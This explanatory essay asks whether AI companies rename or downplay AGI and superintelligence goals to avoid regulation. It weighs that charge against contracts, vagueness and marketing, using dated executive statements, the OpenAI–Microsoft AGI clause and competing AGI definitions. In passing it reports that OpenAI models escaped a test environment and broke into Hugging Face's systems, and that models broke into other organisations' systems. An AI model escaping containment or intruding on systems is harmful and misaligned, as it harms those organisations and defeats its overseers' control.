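# Whether AI developers downplay or rename their most ambitious goals to avoid regulation

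## The accusation and what would prove it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, are trying to build artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. Their executives have called this aim "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "superintelligence" and several other things, and the favoured name has changed more than once. Some critics think the companies drop or soften such terms to avoid regulation while still building the same systems. Others attribute the changes to the vagueness of the terms, to contracts or to ordinary salesmanship.

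Max Tegmark made the accusation against OpenAI in August 2025. He is a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told CNBC that summer that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025) that Tegmark saw this as a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while it built ever more powerful models, rather than as scientific humility. He said it was smarter for companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors" and compared them to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug, but he offered no document to support the accusation.

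In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a milder point. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" when he left the company. Adler told Goldman that some companies explicitly aim to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". His claim is only about the goal, so it would hold even if Altman had innocent reasons for disliking the word.

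AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence is a more ambitious goal, which the policy researcher Helen Toner describes as AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways. Recursive self-improvement is the stage at which AI systems design and train the next generation of AI with little human involvement. OpenAI treats that stage as a goal and in June 2026 predicted it would arrive by March 2028, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

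In autumn 2026 President Trump signed an order making "superintelligence" the federal government's word for AI in general, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026). Elon Musk then announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. A company's use of the word in this looser sense is not evidence about its goals.

### Four claims in one

Tegmark's charge combines four claims:

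1. The company changed its public wording.
2. It kept the same goal.
3. Avoiding regulation was one of its reasons for changing the wording.
4. The change reduced scrutiny from lawmakers, regulators or the public.

Each claim can be true without the next. A company might stop talking about AGI because it has given up on building it. Daniel Saks, who runs the AI company Landbase, told Goldman that the future lies in models specialised for particular fields, and a developer who came to agree would change both its words and its plans. OpenAI does not appear to have done this. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that, in the month Goldman's article appeared, Altman predicted the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. That spending is weaker evidence than a research target, because data centres also run ordinary chatbots.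 But OpenAI also has a research target. *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reports that the company wants a "true automated AI researcher" in less than two years.

A company can also keep its goal but describe it differently for reasons unrelated to regulators, and most of the dispute is about this possibility. A company can also try to escape scrutiny and fail. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", according to The National's *Bernie Sanders warns tech entrepreneurs over dangers of unregulated AI* (2026). He wrote because the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, regardless of what the companies called their goals.

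Even the change in wording is uneven. Two months after Goldman announced that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion, Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) described AGI as a "rallying cry" for the leading labs. In March 2026, several of those labs still said they were racing toward it, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone making the charge therefore has to name a company, a speaker and a date.

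Proving the accusation also requires separating renaming from downplaying. Renaming means changing the word for a goal while the goal stays the same. Downplaying means presenting a goal or capability as smaller, later or less certain than the speaker believes it is. Altman renamed without downplaying when he proposed on a podcast, as Windows Central reported, that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to superintelligence, a larger ambition. An executive could downplay without renaming by telling a committee that AGI is decades off while planning for it within three years. A transcript can show renaming, but establishing downplaying requires knowing what the speaker believed.

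### What each explanation would lead one to expect

A developer might change its wording for four reasons other than avoiding regulation: the term is too vague, a contract makes it costly to use, expectations have grown too high, or products need friendlier marketing. Each of the five reasons should leave a different pattern of evidence.

| Reason for the change | When the wording shifts | Before which audience | At which companies | If the reason goes away |
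|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding regulation | Around bills, hearings and inquiries | Softest before lawmakers, bolder before investors and recruits | Those that the proposed rules would bind | Ambitious words return as the threat of rules fades |
| Vague term | Gradually, as AI starts to meet some definitions and miss others | The same before everyone | All of them, and outsiders with nothing to gain | Does not apply while the vagueness lasts; speakers switch to more exact terms |
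| Costly contract | Around negotiations | All public audiences, above all on whether AGI has arrived | Only the parties to the contract | The parties speak freely soon after the terms change |
| Inflated expectations | After rumours and disappointing launches | Customers, investors and fans | Those whose products fell short | Bold words return with a strong model |
| Friendlier marketing | Around product launches | Customers, while researchers keep the old words | Those competing for the same buyers | The words follow whatever sells next |

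A company may have several of these reasons at once, so a good fit for one row does not rule out the others.

Tegmark's remark about investors offers the best test of the regulation motive because it could be proved wrong. If a chief executive describes the same goal in the same terms to a Senate committee and to shareholders, the executive is not hiding it from the committee. It also matters which companies soften their language. In a letter published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "delivering superintelligence to everyone". He accepted that some government policy was necessary but called the push to slow AI down ill-conceived, The National reported. Zuckerberg opposes regulation meant to slow AI down while stating his goal openly, so the charge cannot hold for the whole industry.

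OpenAI's recent conduct also fits the accusation poorly. In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release, although Trump had dismissed the need for new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, as Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reported. But none of this shows how OpenAI acted in August 2025. A company can avoid a subject one year and try to write the rules for it the next, and experts who spoke to the Associated Press suspected that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own oversight.

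People with no product to sell also complain that the term AGI is vague. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that today's systems already meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the word no longer has a single clear meaning for listeners. Altman was also complaining about the term before the CNBC interview. He told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. At a conference later that year, he said the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter" because people define it differently (AI Magazine, 2025). OpenAI already had a five-level scale for its progress by July 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and Altman later presented the levels as more specific than asking whether a system is AGI.

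Such a long record makes a pretext less likely. But Altman kept using the term. In the same month that he called it sloppy, he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". In May 2026 he was promoting "personal AGI", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*. If he had given up the term because he thought it meant nothing, he would have had little reason to use it in a slogan.

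The contract explanation concerns the "AGI clause", the terms in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a major backer, that changed the two companies' rights once OpenAI declared AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the companies removed the clause in April 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing on the new model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". This was 129 days after the removal, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). If the contract had been holding OpenAI back, one would expect roughly this sequence of events.

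The clause had done little to restrain OpenAI's talk of AGI, though. Shortly before it ended, Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that, with text models, "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had also just created a division called "AGI Deployment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. So the clause can explain caution about announcing that AGI had arrived, but it does much less to explain caution about naming AGI as the aim, and it doesn't explain the behavior of companies that never signed it.

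Goldman's own explanation is that expectations had to come down. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August 2025, struck many people as a modest improvement, and Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch. The timing only partly fits, since the phrase "a very sloppy term" was used seven months before GPT-5 was released. Rumours may have created a need to lower expectations earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reports that Altman told fans to do so that January, after claims spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. The bold language that came with GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, fits Goldman's explanation well. It fits the contract explanation equally well, because the clause had gone by then, so this one event can't distinguish between them.

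Testing the accusation by timing also requires correct dates. Goldman's article gives 2024 as the date of the Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* confirms that the paper appeared in 2023, more than two years before Altman's CNBC remark.

Marketing is the hardest explanation to disprove, because it can explain both why companies drop a word and why they start using it again. When Microsoft formed a team in November 2025 to pursue "humanist superintelligence", Fortune (2025) called the idea "better marketing than science". "Humanist" and "personal" sound friendly, but "superintelligence" does not, and Altman himself has said that the word will not make the technology less frightening. A marketing explanation is worth testing only if whoever proposes it states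 in advance which buyers a company hopes to please and which word puts them off.

Tegmark assumes that investors want to hear about AGI, but Shay Boloor, a market strategist at Futurum Equities, told Goldman that markets reward execution over vague talk of "someday superintelligence". If Boloor is right, softer language pleases both shareholders and regulators, so comparing what developers tell each group would miss a real attempt to avoid regulation.

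### Why motive is the hardest part to prove

Transcripts can show that developers changed their wording, and budgets and research plans can show whether they also changed their goal. Their reasons are harder to document. Altman could sincerely believe that AGI is a useless term and also be glad that this makes it hard to write into a statute.

A pattern of convenient ambiguity does not settle the matter either. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words such as "reasoning" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. A speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged. They call this strategic, but their definition requires only that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, not that anyone intends to deceive. By that standard, a company could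 benefit from confusion about AGI for years without any employee having planned it.

An incentive to avoid regulation does not show that a developer intends to avoid it. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the working definition of AGI can trigger or defer regulation. But every developer has that incentive, including those that discuss superintelligence in every letter to shareholders. Critics have also inferred different motives from the same behaviour. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge concluded that executives retreated from the term "AGI" in August 2025 because it got in the way of making money. That June, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had argued in Tech Policy Press that talking about AGI is a way to avoid accountability. If both using the word and dropping it count as evasion, word choice alone is not enough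 to establish a motive.

Proof would have to come from inside a company. Goldman's article mentions a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate the company's ability to declare AGI. That is close to the right kind of evidence, but the concern was a contract rather than regulation. Proof of the accusation would be a message, a memo or a set of board minutes in which staff choose their wording with a bill or an inquiry in mind. It could also be a draft of congressional testimony with "AGI" struck out and a comment giving the reason, speaking notes telling executives to avoid the word in front of lawmakers, or written instructions to lobbyists. Such documents usually become public through lawsuits, subpoenas and whistleblowers.

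Short of that, the best evidence comes from comparing what a company tells legislators with what it tells investors in the same weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to list their shares, Daily Sabah reported. A company faces legal liability if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so a prospectus is a good document to compare with testimony. A mismatch could still have an innocent explanation, since investors and senators ask different questions.

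Internal documents could also clear a company. If OpenAI's files included a 2024 style guide that replaced "AGI" with named milestones for every audience and cited reader confusion as the reason, Tegmark's account of the CNBC remark would be hard to defend.

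## How the companies' words changed, and when

Internal documents of that kind rarely surface, but the companies have made many dated public statements. OpenAI has the fullest public record. Altman publishes essays under his own name, and for almost seven years the company's contract with Microsoft depended on the meaning of AGI.

### New names for the goal

The drift away from "AGI" began well before Tegmark complained about it. In September 2024 Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay about the future that never mentions AGI, though it says superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* and called his subject "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Goldman reports that Amodei disliked the term AGI and thought powerful AI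 could arrive by 2027.

Amodei renamed the goal without making it less ambitious. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, still uses the term "powerful AI" and warns that humanity is about to be handed "almost unimaginable power". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. If he had chosen the phrase to keep lawmakers calm, he would hardly have published such a warning.

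Altman went back to using the term AGI in January 2025. The sentence Goldman quoted from his essay *Reflections*, which says he is confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, continues "as we have traditionally understood it". In the next paragraph, Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He was presenting superintelligence as a target after AGI, so this was a publicly announced change of goal.

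A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman used "AGI" 13 times and never used "superintelligence". He called AGI "a weakly defined term" but defined it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This definition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which required systems to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A search for new terms alone would miss this change, because Altman kept the old term and loosened its definition.

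By June 2025 the proportions had reversed. In *The Gentle Singularity* Altman mentioned AGI once and superintelligence five times, and he wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He published it two months before GPT-5 was released, so disappointment with GPT-5 cannot have caused the switch.

In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Goldman reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump White House, called AGI "overhyped". His view complicates the accusation that companies play down their goals to avoid regulation, because OpenAI had little to gain from talking down AGI to an administration whose own AI chief was already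 doing so. It may have had more to gain with state legislatures and European regulators.

Other companies were choosing new names in the same period:

- **Meta.** Zuckerberg had earlier committed the company to "building full general intelligence". In July 2025 he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each person pursue their own aims.
- **Amazon.** Its San Francisco lab works towards "useful general intelligence", meaning mainly agents that can do what people do on a computer. The lab belongs to a division that Amazon calls AGI.
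- **Microsoft.** In November 2025 it adopted "humanist superintelligence".
- **Google DeepMind.** Its executives largely stayed with AGI. Goldman found them, along with some at Anthropic, still calling themselves "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is near or at least that models will keep improving.

The friendly adjectives in Meta's and Microsoft's phrases do not make the goal smaller. Both companies say they intend to build superintelligence, which is more ambitious than AGI and would not reassure a senator alarmed by AGI. Amazon's phrase comes closest to downplaying, since general intelligence is a smaller goal than superintelligence and "useful" narrows it further, but Amazon's lab works on computer-using agents and may simply be describing its work.

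Companies could still use the word "superintelligence" for a more modest claim than it suggests. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that within a couple of years AI might make scientific discoveries that people cannot make unaided, and that this would start to feel like "something we could properly call superintelligence". Toner's definition is far more demanding because it covers most or all abilities. A system could make discoveries in chemistry that no chemist could and still not meet it. If companies adopt the term and lower its threshold at the same time, they are exaggerating, which is the opposite of what Tegmark alleges.

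### The Charter and "Our principles"

The most widely repeated evidence about OpenAI's wording is the drop in mentions of AGI between its 2018 Charter and its 2026 principles. On 26 April 2026 the company published *Our principles* (2026), signed by Altman, which sets out five commitments: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) reported that the Charter mentions AGI twelve times and the new text twice, and ruled out an editing oversight. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that OpenAI was less concerned with AGI than before.

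The counts are right, and they understate the drop because the newer text is longer. The OpenAI Charter runs to about 430 words and "Our principles" to about 1,100:

- Charter: 12 ÷ 430 × 1,000 ≈ 28 mentions of AGI per 1,000 words
- "Our principles": 2 ÷ 1,100 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 mentions per 1,000 words

The rate per 1,000 words fell fifteenfold, while the raw count fell sixfold. Part of the drop in the rate is a change of vocabulary. Altman also wrote "superintelligence" once and "truly general AI" once, and neither term appears in the Charter. Including them brings his total to four mentions, or about 3.6 per 1,000 words, which is still a large fall of roughly eightfold.

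The meaning of this change is much less clear. The two texts serve different purposes. The Charter, written for a small research lab, defined AGI and then made promises about it, so the word had to recur. Altman wrote "Our principles" for a company with products to sell and data centres to build, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described it partly as a justification for OpenAI's more unusual business decisions. The texts also have different signatures, and perhaps different authors.

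*Three Observations* is a better comparison for "Our principles" because Altman wrote both and they are about the same length. He used the term "AGI" 13 times in *Three Observations*, but only once in *The Gentle Singularity* four months later. Any change in his use of the term had therefore happened by June 2025, and it was not a steady decline over eight years. Counts that vary this much between two essays by the same person are too noisy to establish a trend from two documents. Counts also don't show whether a writer is promising AGI, defining it or mocking it.

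The two mentions that remain are both substantive. One is the mission itself, to ensure "that AGI benefits all of humanity". In the other, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. The word "other" implies that OpenAI is one too. He also opens by asking whether a few companies or people at large will hold the power that superintelligence brings. A lawmaker reading the page could easily tell what OpenAI was trying to build.

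OpenAI's Charter was also still on its website in June 2026. In March 2026, the company's About page linked to the Charter and described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", according to a copy kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki. If OpenAI were trying to hide the term, it would presumably have changed those pages first.

Uncertainty about one of OpenAI's promises matters more to a regulator than the ten missing mentions of AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI said that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Desmarais points out that the 2026 text contains no such promise. Since OpenAI has kept the Charter online and Altman did not write that the new principles replace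 it, an outsider cannot tell whether the promise still stands.

Altman explained the change of emphasis on his blog that month. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. That explanation could be sincere, but it also suited OpenAI. Its rival Anthropic was by then worth about as much as OpenAI, and a promise to assist a leading competitor is harder to keep once there is one.

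### How the AGI clause worked

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a reason to be careful with the word "AGI" that had nothing to do with lawmakers. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract through the companies' announcements.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which nobody could apply with confidence because nobody measures "most economically valuable work".

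The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test had little to do with intelligence, since a sufficiently profitable chatbot could qualify as AGI even if a system that outperformed every scientist but lost money did not.

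The earlier terms also restricted Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI by itself, so Microsoft had its own contractual reason to avoid announcing an AGI programme.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that OpenAI's board no longer had the final say on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology.

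In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. Willison and The Verge both inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Brockman's comment in September about the missing contractual trigger supports their reading.

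The clause gave OpenAI a reason to talk up AGI as well as a reason to avoid the word. While OpenAI's own board could declare AGI, the threat of a declaration gave the company some leverage in negotiations, though a formal declaration might have ended in court. By late 2024 OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a path to a better contract, according to a person familiar with the talks. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and had considered walking away from the deal, Goldman reports.

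In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman added a footnote to the term "AGI" saying that "we do not intend to alter or interpret the definitions and processes" governing the relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly and said he was heading off journalists looking for clicks. The footnote is direct evidence that Altman, or whoever reviewed his draft, had the Microsoft contract in mind. But he still used the term freely in the rest of the essay, so the contract is a poor explanation for why he rarely used it in *The Gentle Singularity* that June.

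### The return of AGI

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's leaders began to say that the future they had been predicting was already here. In July Altman told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses people and begins to drive its own progress. In early August Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, argued in a published conversation, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), that society may have crossed into an AGI era without fully recognising it. On 26 August TIME published Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), which drew on extensive interviews with the company's leaders about their vision, and GPT-6 Astra followed eight days later.

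Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", from the briefing for the GPT-6 Astra launch, made the headlines, but his other remarks that day were more hedged. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and reasonable to call Astra the era's first model. He had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought it had arrived in bits and pieces.

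Pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in a remark Siegler quoted from The New Stack. Siegler took this as effectively admitting that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's mission and the Charter's promise to assist a rival both depend on the word. If AGI is a spiritual concept, no event can trigger that promise, and OpenAI can keep using the word without incurring any obligation. A search for words that companies have stopped using would miss this way of avoiding obligations.

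OpenAI was more restrained in writing. The title of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes the phrase "a new generation of intelligence", and the introduction calls the model the world's smartest and most aligned but doesn't mention AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer remarked on how matter-of-fact the announcement was and asked whether describing AI as a tool was marketing. Brockman answered that human oversight and control must last forever and that this belief shapes whether OpenAI describes AI as a person or as a tool, which he called "something we're very thoughtful about".

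OpenAI's president said that its staff deliberate over vocabulary. He gave a reason of principle and did not mention regulation. In the same interview he said that OpenAI wants "to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack", so the goal was not in doubt. He also called AGI "almost this blurry thing", but he evidently likes using the term anyway.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

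The table sets the changes in wording beside the contract, the pressure from lawmakers and officials, and events in the market.

| Period | Wording | OpenAI–Microsoft contract | Lawmakers and officials | Products and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2024 | Altman omits AGI but predicts superintelligence; Amodei prefers "powerful AI" | OpenAI's board decides when AGI has arrived | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for large models, on 29 September | OpenAI is raising capital |
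| Jan–Feb 2025 | Altman "confident" about building AGI; 13 mentions in one essay | $100 billion profit test; Altman adds his footnote | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January | Rumours that OpenAI has achieved AGI |
| June–July 2025 | "Superintelligence research company"; "personal superintelligence" | Microsoft pushes to drop the clause | Senate votes 99–1 on 1 July against blocking state AI laws | Meta recruits for its new superintelligence lab |
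| Aug 2025 | AGI "not a super-useful term" | Talks continue | EU duties for general-purpose models begin on 2 August; SB 53 is before California's legislature | GPT-5 disappoints |
| Sept–Nov 2025 | Altman on what to "properly call superintelligence"; "humanist superintelligence" | Expert panel introduced; Microsoft free to pursue AGI | California's governor signs SB 53 on 29 September | Spending on data centres grows |
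| April 2026 | Two mentions of AGI in "Our principles" | Payments no longer depend on technology from 27 April | Pentagon in dispute with Anthropic since February | Anthropic valued at about $800 billion |
| July–Sept 2026 | "In the singularity"; "Welcome to the AGI era" | No AGI trigger | Sanders demands a halt; the US government reviews Astra before release | GPT-6 Astra; OpenAI prepares to list its shares |

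The timing in January 2025 fits the charge that OpenAI plays down its ambitions when regulation seems likely and speaks more boldly when it seems less so. Altman wrote with great confidence about AGI two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had already promised to do. August 2025 also fits, because European obligations had just taken effect and a California bill was under consideration.

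What developers said in July 2025 does not fit the claim that they play down their goals to avoid regulation. The Senate had just left the states free to regulate AI, which should have made developers more guarded, yet Zuckerberg promised everyone superintelligence that month. Altman also forecast superintelligence in an interview with *Die Welt*, around the week that California's SB 53 was awaiting the governor's signature.

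The idea that developers downplay their goals to avoid regulation fits the summer of 2026 worst of all, because OpenAI announced the AGI era while officials were paying close attention. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government for review before releasing it, under a voluntary agreement whose details are not public, Forlini reports.

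Tegmark could answer that OpenAI was by then trying to write the rules. But if soft words count as avoiding regulation and bold words count as a new way of avoiding it, no evidence about when the wording changed could disprove that account. A company can also use bold language while resisting restrictions. On the podcast where he said humanity was already in the singularity, Altman described the present struggle as "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and said that trading liberty for safety has always been a net loss in the long run, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

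Microsoft announced its superintelligence team within weeks of gaining the contractual right to pursue AGI independently. This is clearer evidence that contracts affected the companies' wording than Brockman's remark in September. Anthropic had no clause restricting its pursuit of AGI, and Amodei's vocabulary barely changed between 2024 and 2026, as one would expect if contracts were the reason for the changes elsewhere.

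One exception is Altman's podcast remark in late 2025 that AGI "kinda went whooshing by." The clause was still in force, and an expert panel had to verify any declaration, but he evidently felt free to joke about AGI's arrival.

**Inflated expectations.** On 8 August 2025 Altman conceded that the GPT-5 rollout had been "more bumpy than we hoped for" (Willison 2025), and he dismissed AGI on CNBC within the same few days. This is the closest match in the table. But the following month he told a German newspaper that superintelligence was plausible within a couple of years, which someone who wanted to cool expectations would not have said. GPT-5 may well have made AGI an embarrassing word for a few weeks, but OpenAI's predictions did not become more modest.

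The vagueness of the term "AGI" explains little, since Brockman, like Altman, calls it vague and still uses it. Marketing is a plausible explanation for the launch briefing, but a weaker one than Siegler suggests. If OpenAI had thought the term would sell subscriptions, it would presumably have put it at the top of the launch page. Brockman reserved it for reporters, whose headlines investors also read.

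That points to the first of several confounders, OpenAI's planned share listing. The company shut its video app Sora as it cut back projects ahead of the offering, The Indian Express reports. Investors may pay more for a company that has reached AGI, but securities law punishes executives who mislead them. "I personally believe" suits an executive facing both pressures, though nothing shows that Brockman chose it for that reason.

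Competition is another explanation for the change in wording. When several companies claim to be building AGI, the term no longer sets any of them apart, and a new one might. Meta was hiring researchers away from its rivals in mid-2025 and had good reason to offer them a grander goal. Axios reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of the Astra launch, so a claim about AGI helped OpenAI stand out.

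A more basic problem is that some legislature is nearly always considering an AI bill. Any date in 2025 falls within a month of a vote, a hearing or a deadline, so it is easy to find soft language that coincides with pending rules. A fair test would fix the window in advance, say thirty days before a vote, and compare every recorded statement inside it with every statement outside it. The statements in the table were not collected that way, and most of them became known because a journalist found them striking.

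There are few companies to compare. Half a dozen developers account for nearly all of this language, and about half of the examples come from Altman alone. His vocabulary could have changed because of a strategy, a contract or simply what he had been reading at the time.

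## Whether AGI is too vague a term to use

Altman says he objects to the term "AGI" because people define it differently. If he is right, a company with nothing to hide could drop the word for clarity. The simplest check is to apply the main definitions to one AI system and see whether it counts as AGI under some but not others.

### Four definitions

Two of the definitions compared here come from OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its 2023 agreement with Microsoft, which contained a profit test. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted human intelligence tests in *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

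| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most of it | Nobody named in the Charter; under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI's board and later an expert panel |
| Levels of AGI | Skill and breadth at non-physical tasks | Several levels; "Competent AGI" at least equals the median skilled adult at most of them | Whoever runs a standard benchmark, once one exists |
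| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | A score of 100% | Anyone willing to run the tests |
| Profit test | Profits | About $100 billion | OpenAI and Microsoft |

The Charter definition concerns something people care about, but OpenAI did not specify which jobs count, which workers a system has to beat or how much supervision it may have. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no well-defined economic value. They also object that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of, so they prefer to measure what a system can do rather than what it has done. On their scale, the Charter definition best matches "Virtuoso AGI", which is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and two levels above "Competent AGI", the level they think fits most other definitions.

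Their scale runs from "Emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. It also separates narrow systems from general ones. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", because the models matched skilled adults at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees too.

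The larger difficulty is that nobody has settled which tasks to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed testing ten mental faculties with private questions, having an outside party audit the questions and results, and comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. But they found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

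Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The total can therefore mislead, since a system could score 90% and still lack this ability. Graders also have to use judgment, so two of them could give the same system different scores.

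Tegmark and Eric Schmidt are among the paper's 33 authors. Two months before it came out, Tegmark had accused OpenAI of avoiding the term "AGI" to escape regulation. The paper's definition would make it harder to justify avoiding the term because it is vague.

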